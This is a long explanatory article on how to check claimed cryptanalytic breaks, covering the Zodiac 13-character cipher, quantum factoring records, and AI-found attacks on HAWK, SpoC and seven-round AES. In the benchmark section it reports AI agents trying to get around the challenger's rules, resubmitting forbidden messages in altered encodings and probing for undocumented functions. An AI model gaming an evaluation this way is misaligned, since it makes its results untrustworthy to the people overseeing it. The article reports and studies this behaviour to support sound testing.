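For ordinary text, *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives unicity distances of 18.8 characters for a 128-bit key and 37.6 for a 256-bit key, so one readable paragraph is enough to confirm an AES key.

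The unicity distance formula is too optimistic for very short texts. A Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, has only 26 keys, and the formula gives about 1.5 letters. Shannon worked through an example that began in the middle of the word "increases". After four letters, two readings were still plausible, and the wrong one had a probability of 63% and was not ruled out until the fifth letter. The textbook *Cryptography* also warns that the estimate may be inaccurate for short messages.

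### The Zodiac killer's 13 characters

The serial killer who called himself the Zodiac murdered five people in California in the late 1960s and sent ciphers to newspapers. One cipher, from 1970, consists of the words "My name is" followed by 13 characters. Alex Baber, an amateur investigator, says he used AI to solve it and that the name is Marvin Merrill. This was an alias of Marvin Margolis, whom police had questioned about the 1947 murder of Elizabeth Short, known as the Black Dahlia. The Los Angeles Times publicized the claim in a report that Gruber (2025) quoted that December.

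FindTube's *Zodiac and Black Dahlia SOLVED! By Sherlock or Charlatan?* is the transcript of a video in which David Oranchak, who helped to solve another of the killer's ciphers, goes through Baber's method. Baber writes the first six characters in one row, leaves a blank, and writes the other seven backwards underneath:

```
1 2 3 4 5 6 7
A E N ⊕ ⑧ K _
M A N ⊥ ⑧ M ⑧
```

Baber then rearranges the columns, which he can do in 5,040 ways, and replaces each symbol with a letter. In the order 3457216, the rows become N⊕⑧_EAK and N⊥⑧⑧AMM. Reading N as M, ⊕ as A, ⑧ as R and so on turns them into MARVIN and MERRILL. Baber says his software started from 71 million names and that he narrowed them in stages to 184, 35, 14 and finally one.

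Ed Giorgio, a former chief codebreaker and codemaker at the National Security Agency, reviewed Baber's solution with two colleagues and endorsed it. They pointed out that cryptography manuals describe similar rearrangements, and they found that Short's first name, ELIZABETH, works as a keyword that produces Baber's column order. Dropping the first E and the Z leaves LIABETH. Numbering those letters from 1 to 7 and then putting them in alphabetical order gives 3457216.

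But Baber's method is so flexible that it produces many other names. The column order 3526471 gives JOSEPH JOHNSON, one of the alternatives Oranchak lists, if N stands for J, ⑧ for O, E and ⊥ for S, A for H, K for E, M for N and ⊕ for P. In this reading two symbols stand for S, while in Baber's no two symbols share a letter, but the killer's longer ciphers also used several symbols for one letter. Oranchak has found close to 80,000 names with Baber's steps, along with phrases such as "known by nobody". According to Defector's *Michael Connelly Should Stick To Fake Crime*, Baber accepts that Marvin Merrill is one of thousands of possibilities.

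The reason is that the cipher, at 13 letters, is shorter than its unicity distance. Each of its eight different symbols could stand for any of 26 letters, which gives 26^8 substitutions, and the 5,040 column orders bring the total to about 10^15 keys, or 2^50. Dividing 50 by 3.2 gives a unicity distance of about 16 letters. For a cipher of 13 letters, the formula predicts about 300 readable solutions. Oranchak found far more, probably because the figure of 3.2 comes from long stretches of prose, and names are much less predictable.

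Many readings fit even without rearranging. Cipher Mysteries (2017) mentions "Laura Catapult" and "Gary Lyle Large". Elsewhere, the blog favours "Alfred E. Neuman", the mascot of MAD magazine, but that reading requires the killer to have made one mistake.

Baber responds that he excluded names that didn't belong to real people. That helps only if the killer used a real name that appears in the records and spelled it correctly. The killer had written in an earlier cipher that he would not give his name.

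The keyword doesn't support the argument either. Defector reports a cryptanalyst's finding that MONASTICISM gives the same column order as ELIZABETH under the same rules. The orders match if one keeps only the last copy of each repeated letter and then drops whichever remaining letter comes last in the alphabet, which is T in MONASTICISM and Z in ELIZABETH. Oranchak's "one girl" gives the same order without dropping any letters. With only 5,040 possible orders and permission to drop letters, a dictionary search was bound to find keywords, and some were likely to seem meaningful to people who already had a suspect in mind.

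Supporters later offered a second cipher as confirmation. Halk TV's *Zodiac dosyasında deprem* reports that Baber and a Swedish amateur, Thomas Hefner, found the same name in the 18 unsolved characters at the end of the killer's first cipher, after removing filler letters. Giorgio argues that two independent ciphers are unlikely to give the same answer by chance. This argument would be strong if the solvers had fixed the method in advance and hadn't known which name to look for. But a 13-letter name leaves five of the 18 characters to discard, and there are 8,568 ways to choose them, before any rearranging.

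Evidence from outside the cipher could still support the name, but the evidence made public so far is weak. Defector found newspaper items that place Merrill in the San Diego area, some 500 miles from San Francisco, around the time of several of the killer's crimes and letters. Baber could not produce the documents that he said would place Merrill near the scenes. Police had eliminated Merrill as a suspect in the Short case. No judicial authority had confirmed the identification by late October 2026, according to Vibration's *Le tueur du Zodiaque démasqué par l’intelligence artificielle ?* (2026).

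*The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke, 2024) describes how a much longer cipher from the same killer was solved after 51 years. This cipher combines rearrangement with substitution and has 63 different symbols, so it has far more possible keys than the short one. There are 26^63, or about 2^296, possible substitutions, but about 93 letters (296 / 3.2) should be enough to single out the right one. Testing a billion rearrangements as well would add only nine or ten letters. That leaves well over 200 characters to check the solution against, and they also read as English, apart from some spelling mistakes and irregularities in the cipher.

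## Does a correct answer show that the attack method works?

The checks described so far can confirm a factorisation or a key without anyone knowing how the agent found it. But if the agent claims that its method works on other numbers or keys, one correct answer is weak evidence for that claim. The number or key may have been unusually easy to break, the agent may have come across the secret somewhere, or it may have exploited a mistake in one program rather than a weakness in the scheme itself.

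### Factorisations by quantum computer

Physicists have run into this problem for more than twenty years. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly on a large and reliable enough quantum computer. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) review the results since then in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, a satirical but technically serious paper. A group at IBM factored 15 in 2001, another group factored 21 in 2012, and an attempt at 35 failed in 2019. In the abstract of their OpenSSL Conference talk (2025), Gutmann and Neuhaus say that 21 is still the largest number anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm.

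People agree that 15 = 3 × 5 but dispute what the quantum computer contributed. To factor N, Shor's algorithm starts from a number a, and the quantum part finds its period, the smallest positive exponent r for which a^r leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 15 and a = 7, the successive powers leave remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7^2 leaves remainder 4. Subtracting and adding 1 gives the factors 3 and 5.

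The experiments with 15 and 21 used a "compiled" form of the algorithm, in which experimenters simplify the quantum circuit using what they already know about the answer. According to Gutmann and Neuhaus, this reduced the number of qubits (quantum bits) needed from 8 to 2 for 15, and from 10 to 2 for 21. Someone who knows the factors can always choose an a whose period is 2, such as 4 for N = 15, since 4^2 = 16, which is one more than 15. Finding such an a without knowing the factors is as hard as factoring the number. In 2013 John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alex Vargo mocked the practice by "factoring" a 20,000-digit number with two qubits.

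In 2024 researchers announced that they had factored RSA-2048 numbers on a device made by D-Wave. They had chosen ten moduli for the purpose, each the product of two primes either 2 or 6 apart. This is the easiest case of the difference-of-squares trick. N is either x^2 − 1 or x^2 − 9, where x is the number halfway between the primes, so one can add 9 to N and take the square root. If the root is exact, the primes are 6 apart, and if there is a remainder of 8, they are 2 apart. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program to do this on a VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. It factored all ten numbers in an emulator, and the original machine would have needed about 16.5 seconds for each. Software that generates real RSA keys avoids primes anywhere near this close together.

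A program can produce a run of correct answers even when the method contributes nothing. In a forum thread that sebgan (2025) opened about the paper, a commenter describes an experiment in which the quantum-computing researcher Craig Gidney used Shor's algorithm to factor every odd composite number up to 255, although his quantum circuits were so noisy that their output was meaningless. When Gidney replaced the circuits with a random-number generator, the program did just as well. Shor's algorithm tests each candidate with ordinary arithmetic and tries another if that one fails, and with numbers this small, random candidates soon succeed.

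Schneier (2025), in *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, sums up the charge as "everyone has been cooking the books". Gutmann and Neuhaus propose that, for future claims, an outsider should pick two random primes of 64 or 128 bits that are far apart, multiply them, give the experimenters only the product, and throw the primes away. Under their rules, the experimenters must factor ten such products and may not first use an ordinary computer to turn the problem into a different one.

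Most of these rules are easy to enforce because anyone can generate the numbers and check the answers, but enforcing the ban on ordinary computers would require someone to watch the experiment. A Raspberry Pi can easily factor numbers of this size, so ten correct answers would not show that the quantum device had produced them.

An instance can also be easy without anyone having rigged it. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen recovered five keys for McEliece, an encryption system from the 1970s, with an attack that came out of experiments with AI. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published the five public keys as challenges in 2023 and 2024. The number in each challenge's name measures how much work a simple exhaustive search would take, and each extra point doubles the work. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that the attack broke TII-252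 in just over six minutes on a laptop but took four and a half hours on a server to break TII-129, which should have been vastly easier by that scale.

The keys are correct, and he checked them with the official scripts. But his attack works only for particular parameters, and he doesn't count the five keys as evidence against Classic McEliece, the version that is now an international standard. Someone who knew only that an AI-assisted attack had solved a "252-bit" McEliece challenge would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

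### Fresh challenges

Using a fresh challenge solves most of these problems. Fluri and colleagues automate this in *CryptanalysisBench* with a program, called the challenger, that holds the secrets and draws new ones for every session. In one common game, the agent may ask the challenger to decrypt any message except the one the agent is supposed to break. At the end, the agent must submit a script that runs without help, and the benchmark runs it in new sessions under a time limit.

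The challenger has to be separate from the agent's environment. When the agents judged a full-strength scheme to be secure, most spent their remaining time looking for a way around the rules. They tried resubmitting the forbidden message with extra spaces or a different encoding, and searched the challenger for undocumented functions. GPT-5.5 did this most aggressively, with hundreds of automated sessions per attempt. If such an agent had access to the machine where the key is stored, it might well find the key there.

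One success in a fresh session is enough to rule out luck if the goal is to find a key, forge a signature or produce a collision, because a guess has practically no chance of succeeding. More successes are needed in a yes-or-no game, where a guess is right half the time. In a typical game, the attacker submits two messages, the challenger encrypts one of them, and the attacker says which.

This is why the benchmark requires at least 17 wins in 20 games. Someone who guesses is equally likely to produce any of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 sequences of wins and losses. Of these, 1,140 have exactly 17 wins, 190 have 18, 20 have 19 and one has 20. That makes 1,351 passing sequences, so a guesser passes with probability 0.13%. This figure applies to a single submission. If an agent could submit a thousand different guessing scripts, the chance that at least one passed would be over 70%.

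The rule also rejects some genuine attacks. An attack that wins 60% of games exploits a real weakness, since the attacker should win no more than half by guessing. But that attack would win at least 17 of 20 games less than 2% of the time, and reliably distinguishing it from guessing would take hundreds of games.

A person who has received an attack program from an agent can carry out the same kind of test:

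1. Save a copy of the program and don't let the agent change it afterwards.
2. On a separate machine, generate a new key with the scheme's official software.
3. Give the program only what the claimed attack requires, such as the public key or a set of encrypted texts.
4. Check the key it returns, as described in the previous section.
5. Repeat this with new keys. Decide in advance how many, and count every failure.
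6. Run the program on a version of the scheme that it isn't supposed to break.

The last step is to run a control, as Gidney did with random numbers. For instance, Anthropic's attack on 13 rounds of LEA should fail against the full 24 rounds. If the program still returned the right key, it would almost certainly be getting the key some other way, perhaps from a file or from a key generator with predictable output.

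### How many successes are enough?

If an attack works on a fraction p of all keys, the chance that it works on all n keys drawn at random is p^n. An attack that works on 90% of keys will succeed ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten successes don't rule out a failure rate of one in ten. The same attack would succeed fifty times in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

A common convention is to reject any value of p that would have given the observed result less than 5% of the time. The smallest value not rejected satisfies p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n). This is a lower bound on the success rate at 95% confidence, which means that a tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it too high at most one time in twenty.

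| Successes, with no failures | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 149 | 98% |
| 299 | 99% |

If an attack succeeds on all n keys in a long run, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A test with one failure is still useful, but the minimum success rate it supports is lower. An attack that succeeds on 49 keys out of 50 has a success rate of at least 91%, with the same confidence.

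How high the bound on the attack's success rate needs to be depends on how the result will be used. A company trying to recover its own lost keys wants an attack that works nearly every time. Someone deciding whether to keep using a scheme should worry even if the attack opens only one account in twenty, and a single success on a fresh key already supports a bound of 5%.

The calculation is valid only if the tester counts every run. An attack that works on half of all keys will succeed on every key in about one of every 32 batches of five, so an agent that repeats the experiment and reports its best batch can make the attack look very reliable. The keys must also come from the same generator that real users use. The bound covers only the version of the scheme that was tested, so a thousand successes against a small version provide no statistical evidence about a larger one.

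### Design flaws and programming errors

An attack may succeed on every fresh key and still not reveal a weakness in the scheme. In *CryptanalysisBench*, agents attack the reference code that the designers submitted, including any bugs. The 14 full-strength breaks all come from the part of the benchmark for which Fluri and colleagues knew of no attack fast enough to serve as a test. Ten of them relied on bugs in the reference code. In the encryption scheme EMBLEM, a routine that should have supplied random values returned an uninitialised one, which filled part of the public key with zeros. The code for the hash function Twister mixed up bits with larger units and skipped parts of the message. Any program that followed the specification would have resisted these attacks.

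A programmer could follow the LIMA or DAGS specification exactly and still produce an insecure program, because each specification leaves something out. LIMA's doesn't require programs to reject numbers written in a non-standard form. An attacker can therefore rewrite the encrypted message they are supposed to break so that its bytes differ but it still decrypts to the same thing, then ask for the decryption of the rewritten version. All five models found this. The DAGS specification uses one hash function for three purposes without saying how to keep those uses separate.

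Only SpoC and KINDI were broken through design flaws, and a mistaken security proof had concealed the one in KINDI. With sixteen hours per task instead of two, the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, broke nine more schemes at full strength, again mostly because of defects in the code.

Fluri and colleagues sorted the wins by reading the agents' logs and comparing the attacks with the specifications, which takes expertise. Someone without it can partly sort them by running each attack against a second implementation that a different programmer wrote from the specification. If the attack fails there, it probably relied on a bug in the first program. If it works on both, the fault is more likely to be in the specification or the design, unless the second programmer copied from the first. The official test examples don't settle the question, because designers often generate them with the same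 reference code. Even an attack that relies on a bug works against anyone running the faulty program.

Shrinking a scheme to make it easier to attack can introduce new faults. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 propose weaker versions of many of the schemes, and each of the five models scored eight or nine wins only because of errors in the shrinking. In one small version of Twister, a shortened loop kept the last parts of a message from affecting the hash, so anyone could change them and get a collision.

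A sound attack on a small version of a cipher may not extend to the full version. The best published attacks on AES that Fluri and colleagues list take roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Anthropic's attack from July lowers the seven-round figure to 2^89, but the seventh round still multiplies the work by far more than the sixth.

The clearest case of an agent finding a design flaw involves SpoC, a candidate in a NIST competition for ciphers that run on small devices. SpoC encrypts messages and adds a tag that reveals tampering. It works on a block of data called the state, which initially contains the key and a nonce, a number that should differ for every message. A fixed public procedure, the permutation, scrambles the state between steps. Anyone can run the permutation backwards, so SpoC is secure only if an attacker never sees the whole state.

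The 128-bit version of SpoC skips an initial scrambling step when there is no message and no accompanying data. The attacker makes two requests with chosen nonces, one for an empty message and one for a single-block message. Together, the two replies reveal the whole state after one permutation, and the attacker runs the permutation backwards to recover the key. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found the attack, using the same two requests, and Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of it. Previous public attacks worked only on versions with fewer steps, or needed a great deal of data to attack the 64-bit version.

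This explanation doesn't depend on the value of the key, so a reader who follows it can see that the attack will work on all 2^128 keys. Anyone who can't follow it can test the attack on a thousand fresh keys, which is practical because each key takes only two requests. A thousand successes would indicate a success rate above 99.7%.

### HAWK before July 2026

HAWK, the signature scheme that Anthropic attacked, is a harder case because the agent's program can break only the smallest version, while the claim covers every version.

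The scheme dates from 2022. Its signatures are small, at 555 bytes, and signing is fast and uses only whole-number arithmetic. On 14 May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the nine schemes still under consideration in a search for signatures that could withstand quantum computers.

HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Many sets of arrows can generate the same grid. The private key is a set of short arrows that generates the simplest grid, the one whose points are lists of whole numbers. The public key gives only the lengths of those arrows and the angles between them.

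In two dimensions, the secret arrows might be (2, 1) and (3, 2). The public key would then contain their squared lengths, 5 and 13, and the number 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8, which together with the lengths determines the angle between them. Someone who knows only 5, 8 and 13 can easily find these arrows, or find (1, 2) and (2, 3), which give the same three numbers and would work just as well. In HAWK-512 the grid has 1,024 dimensions, and the designers expected finding suitable arrows to take about 2^150 operations.

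Other researchers published attacks on HAWK in 2026. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted a claim in the specification about what happens when an attacker registers a public key they made themselves. The reference program hardly checks whether such a key is valid. This is a real flaw, but it doesn't give the attacker anyone else's private key.

On 25 June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, describing a way to recover the private key in polynomial time, which would have made HAWK useless at any size. Their argument depended on four unproven assumptions from number theory, which they called very plausible but hadn't tested by experiment, so they did not claim to have broken HAWK.

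Saarinen tried to run the attack, and over two days he programmed most of it for toy versions of HAWK, using a few hundred prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The method keeps drawing random variants of the problem until it finds an easy one. The size of each version is given by n, the number in names such as HAWK-512. In the smallest version, with n = 8, 17 of 2,467 variants were easy. With n = 16, he found no easy variants among 51.

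Those counts don't prove much on their own. Even if the success rate had stayed at 0.7%, there would have been a 70% chance of 51 failures in a row. The class number, on which the number of tries depends, gave stronger evidence. Its average rose from 242 to 87,330 when n doubled, a factor of about 360, whereas the paper had claimed that the number of tries would grow roughly as n^3, or eightfold. Saarinen traced the discrepancy to the fourth assumption. Independent experiments had confirmed the other three. On 30 June Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that they had miscounted some of the mathematical objects involved and that the algorithm didn't appear to run in polynomial time. Saarinen published his analysis on 5 July in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* (2026).

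### The attack that Claude found

Anthropic's attack, published on 28 July, uses a hidden symmetry. A symmetry of a lattice is a way of moving it so that every point lands on a point and all distances stay the same. Some symmetries are obvious, such as flipping every point to the opposite side of the origin. According to The Hacker News (2026), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a less obvious symmetry would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions. They hadn't found one, so their result didn't affect HAWK at the time.

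The agent found one by looking at how the private key changes under a simple operation. HAWK's keys contain polynomials in a symbol ζ, and replacing ζ with −ζ reverses the sign of every odd power. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) apply this flip to the private key and consider the matrix V that turns the original key into the flipped one.

Nobody can calculate V directly without the private key. But V satisfies equations whose numbers all come from the public key. The solutions to these equations form another lattice, with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of the shortest arrows in it. An attacker can find V by searching this lattice for short arrows. V provides the missing symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method then recovers a key that can sign. Earlier attacks on this type of problem had used only one such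 operation, complex conjugation, which doesn't give as small a lattice.

The operator's background was in theoretical computer science, not lattices. According to Anthropic, human input was mostly project management, such as advice on tracking ideas and choosing software libraries. Two copies of the model considered the key idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, the other made it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

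The model also wrote a program that carried out the whole attack, from public key to private key, to check its idea and convince the operator. A test of an agent's work isn't worth much if the agent wrote every part of it. This one is more convincing because the HAWK designers' key generator produces the HAWK-256 keys, and their reference program confirms that the recovered key can sign a message. Anthropic has released the code, which runs with a single command and takes a few hours on a 96-core server.

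Anthropic says that the expected work to recover a HAWK-256 key was 2^64, and that the model demonstrated 2^38. Straznickas and Weis calculated the second figure rather than measuring it. They used a standard formula, 2^(0.292 × b), where b is the dimension in which the attacker has to search for short vectors. The attack lowers b from 211 to 129, so the formula's result for one search falls from 2^62 to 2^38. The formula leaves out much of the real work. A server with 96 cores runs about 2^51 processor cycles in three hours. The paper's more detailed model, which counts elementary logic operations, gives a drop from 2^74 to 2^52. The recovered keys confirm that the attack is practical at this size, but 2^38 is useful only for comparison with other figures from the same formula.

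### Confirmation and withdrawal

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it before publication. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells security products, reports that a cryptographer replied to the announcement on NIST's public mailing list within about five hours, saying the result had checked out independently. It also reports that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. They had already known about the attack for weeks, so the 17 hours don't measure how long such a check takes.

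Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK was not completely broken. People could still use it securely with larger keys, but it would lose the efficiency that made it attractive. He said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thought in retrospect that only one modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

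Saarinen quotes a stronger claim that Cong Ling, a co-author of the June paper, made on NIST's forum: "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis." Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients well. These people disagree about how much credit the model deserves, but none of them questions whether the attack works. The archive entry for Straznickas and Weis's paper listed no corrections as of 8 August.

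### From HAWK-256 to the larger versions

The published experiments recovered private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, both generated for the test. Every attempt succeeded, and two separate runs on one of the public keys produced different but equally valid private keys. Success on both public keys supports a success rate of at least 22%. More runs on smaller versions, which take 0.7 seconds for n = 16 and 8.6 minutes for n = 128, could give a better bound, but only for those sizes.

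The main reason to expect the attack to work on nearly every HAWK-256 key is a pair of proofs by Straznickas and Weis. The first shows that for every key, at every size HAWK uses, V is one of the shortest arrows in the smaller lattice. The second shows that an attacker who can find shortest arrows in dimension n/2 + 1 can recover the key with a manageable number of searches.

The released program departs from the proven method by using faster searches that usually work but aren't guaranteed to, and by taking two shortcuts in the final stage. The paper makes no provable claim about one of these shortcuts. The successful runs therefore test only part of the theorem, and the program could fail even if the theorem is true. But the program and the proof both use the most original step, the construction of the smaller lattice. If that construction were wrong, the program would have searched in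 the wrong place and would not have found a working key.

There are no recovered keys for HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024, the versions meant for actual use. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512. They give two estimates for each version, one based on the proven number of searches and a lower one that assumes the faster methods keep working as well as expected.

| Version | Search dimension, before and after | Designers' estimate of the cost | Cost with the proven number of searches | Cost with the faster methods |
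|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 452, 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 2^147 |

The figure of 2^108 is the number of searches multiplied by the work each one takes. The proof bounds the number of searches at about 2^22, and the estimate of 2^86 for each search comes from a model of how lattice searches behave in high dimensions. An error in either the proof or the model would affect the total, and a run on HAWK-256 might not reveal it.

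Anthropic's summary, that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, matches only the lower estimates, in which the exponent falls from 150 to 81 for HAWK-512 and from 288 to 147 for HAWK-1024. With the proven number of searches, the exponent falls by 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. All four estimates are for far more computation than anyone can do at present, so neither version is open to a practical attack of this kind.

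## How can an attack that is too expensive to run be checked?

Nobody has run Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES, and nobody will, because it needs the encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, all under the same secret key. Reading that much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years, according to the online walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES*. The claim is that an attacker who had the data could find the key with work equivalent to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, whereas the best earlier attack of the same type takes 2^99.

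Claude Mythos Preview devised the attack. Nasr and Carlini describe it in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, along with the tests that persuaded them it was sound.

### Meeting in the middle

Suppose someone encrypts a message twice with DES, using two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^112 attempts. An attacker who knows the message and the final result can instead encrypt the message with each of the 2^56 possible first keys and store the results in a table. They then decrypt the final result with each possible second key and look up each output in the table. The correct two keys produce the same intermediate value. This takes about 2^57 operations. Some wrong pairs also match by chance, so the attacker needs a second known message and its encryption to rule them out.

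In the attack on seven-round AES, the table covers the four middle rounds. The attacker considers 256 messages that differ in only one byte when they enter those rounds, and looks at one byte of each when they leave, which gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists, but in 2008 Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. Other researchers then shrank the table. It has 2^88 entries in the 2013 attack by Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean, which Claude improved.

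To use the table, the attacker guesses the parts of the key that affect the outer three rounds, undoes those rounds as far as necessary, and looks up the resulting list. A match almost certainly means the guess is right. The attacker has to do this for about 2^72 pairs of messages. Each pair has 2^16 plausible combinations of eight key bytes, and in the 2013 attack, the attacker tries each combination with all 256 values of a ninth byte. That makes 2^72 × 2^16 × 2^8 = 2^96 repetitions.

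### One guess instead of 256

The new attack replaces each list with a fingerprint that is the same for every value of the ninth byte, so it needs one lookup instead of 256 and doesn't have to guess the byte.

Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir had used a simpler trick of this kind in 2010. They noticed that another unknown key byte only changes the order of the list, so they compared lists without regard to order. The ninth byte changes more than the order, because it is used after the S-box, the fixed table that AES uses to replace one byte with another. But the S-box has a simple structure. It takes the reciprocal of the byte, in a special arithmetic with only 256 numbers, then applies a fixed step that anyone can undo.

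Ordinary fractions show why this helps. Suppose the hidden values are 2, 3, 4 and 6. The cipher takes their reciprocals and adds an unknown key number k, so the attacker sees 1/2 + k, 1/3 + k, 1/4 + k and 1/6 + k. Subtracting each of the last three from the first removes k and leaves 1/6, 1/4 and 1/3, whose reciprocals are 6, 4 and 3.

The table contains only the differences between the first hidden value and the others, which are 1, 2 and 4. Their reciprocals are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplying these by 4 and adding 2 gives the attacker's numbers, 6, 4 and 3. The 2 is the first hidden value and the 4 is its square, so the attacker doesn't know either. But multiplying every number by the same amount, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the ratio between two differences. That ratio is (6 − 3)/(6 − 4) = 1.5 for the attacker's numbers and (1 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/2) = 1.5 for the reciprocals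 from the table. The ratios match even though the attacker doesn't know k or any hidden value.

Claude named its idea the Möbius bridge because the two sets of numbers are related by a Möbius transformation. The real fingerprint covers 255 differences and also must not depend on their order. Its final form records which of the 256 possible values occur an odd number of times, then shifts and rescales that record to a standard position.

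### Counting the cost

Nasr and Carlini measure work in table lookups, as earlier researchers did. One AES encryption counts as 160 lookups, because each of its ten rounds looks up 16 bytes in the S-box. The 2013 attack makes 1,280 lookups in each of its 2^96 repetitions, so its total work is equivalent to 2^96 × 1,280 / 160 = 2^99 encryptions.

The bridge cuts the repetitions to 2^88, but computing the fingerprint in the obvious way takes so long that the total time rises slightly. The savings come from shortcuts that the agent found afterwards.

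| Version of the attack | Repetitions | Lookups in each | Total, in encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack | 2^96 | 1,280 | 2^99 |
| Bridge, computed directly | 2^88 | about 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
| With powers of each value stored in advance | 2^88 | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| With similar cases handled one after another | 2^88 | 973 | 2^90.6 |
| With partial decryptions stored | 2^88 | 540 | 2^89.75 |
| With the final form of the fingerprint | 2^88 | 395 | 2^89.3 |

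The later rows depend more on the counting convention, which leaves out several kinds of computation. Nasr and Carlini suggest that a reader who distrusts the finer details of the count should use 2^91.4. Anthropic's "200 to 800 times faster" comes from the range 2^91.4 to 2^89.3.

These totals leave out the work of handling the data. If reading and sorting each of the 2^105 encrypted messages took only as much work as one lookup, this would add about 2^97.7 encryptions, over 300 times as much as the main computation. Including it in both attacks would reduce the speed-up to a factor of about 3.5. Researchers in this field normally leave it out and state data, time and memory separately. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the largest of the three has not improved.

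They therefore also describe a variant that balances messages, work and memory. It needs 2^96.1 messages, 2^96.3 encryptions and 2^96.1 blocks of memory, while the balanced version of the 2013 attack needs 2^97, 2^99 and 2^98. The new variant reduces the work by a factor of 6.5.

Matthew Green doubted the speed-up for a different reason. He pointed out that the analysis exists only on paper, and that the attack might not run faster once somebody worked out all the details.

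The best evidence against this is a set of timings. Nasr and Carlini programmed the two basic steps of each attack for real AES: making one table entry and testing one candidate for the eight key bytes. They timed these steps on the same machine and multiplied each time by the number of repetitions the attack needs. By this estimate, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, compared with about 840 times predicted from the lookup count. Some of the agent's shortcuts also speed up the old attack. When both attacks use those shortcuts, the new one is about 115 times faster, compared with a predicted 256.

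So there is still a speed-up, but it is a little under half the predicted size. The timings don't fully resolve Green's concern, because no run involved more than 2^26 operations, and a machine that had to search a table of about 2^89 entries might behave very differently.

The timings also imply that the full attack would take about 2^98 processor cycles. An ordinary software encryption takes 196 cycles, so the attack is equivalent to 2^90.4 encryptions. Many processors have special AES instructions that encrypt in fewer than six cycles, and the attack is equivalent to 2^95.5 of those faster encryptions. The choice of unit doesn't affect the comparison with the 2013 attack, because it changes both totals by the same factor.

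### Does the right key match?

The attack works only if the right key produces a match and wrong keys rarely do. The algebra in the fractions example addresses the first condition, and Nasr and Carlini consider that part easy to audit.

A reader who checked only the fractions would miss the complications caused by zero. Zero has no reciprocal, so AES arbitrarily uses zero in its place. This breaks the relation for about two of the 255 values on average, and changes the fingerprint about half the time. To get round this, the attacker computes a second fingerprint with an extra zero in the list and looks up both. The attack still fails when the reference value itself is zero, which happens once in 256 cases, so the attacker needs slightly more data.

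### Do wrong keys fail?

A few false matches do no harm, because the attacker can test each one further. Too many would make the attack slower than claimed.

Nasr and Carlini have a proof about false matches, machine-checked in Lean. It shows that if the 255 values are random and independent, the chance that their fingerprint equals any particular stored one is at most 2^-200. But the proof is about the complete fingerprint, while the table stores only 13 bytes of it. The proof also assumes that a wrong guess gives random values, which is the claim in doubt. Nasr and Carlini say that their estimate of false matches depends on experiments, not on the theorem. The walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES* says instead that the theorem checks the bridge identity, so someone relying on it would wrongly think that a computer had verified that identity.

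For the experiments, Nasr and Carlini generated 3 × 10^9 random lists and counted how many pairs of fingerprints agreed in the first byte, the first two bytes, and so on. The early form of the fingerprint had 12 bytes. In the first seven bytes, 64 pairs agreed, as chance predicts. For eight bytes, chance predicts only a quarter of a pair, so the sample was too small to test the other five, and they extrapolated.

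The same experiment on the second fingerprint, the one with the extra zero, shows how risky that is. For the first six bytes, the fingerprint was only slightly weaker than it should have been, but the seventh byte depended almost entirely on the previous six. Someone who stopped at six bytes would have estimated the fingerprint's strength at about 93 bits, meaning that two unrelated lists agree about once in 2^93 cases. That is just above the roughly 91 bits the attack needs. Including the seventh byte lowers the estimate to about 85 bits, which is too weak.

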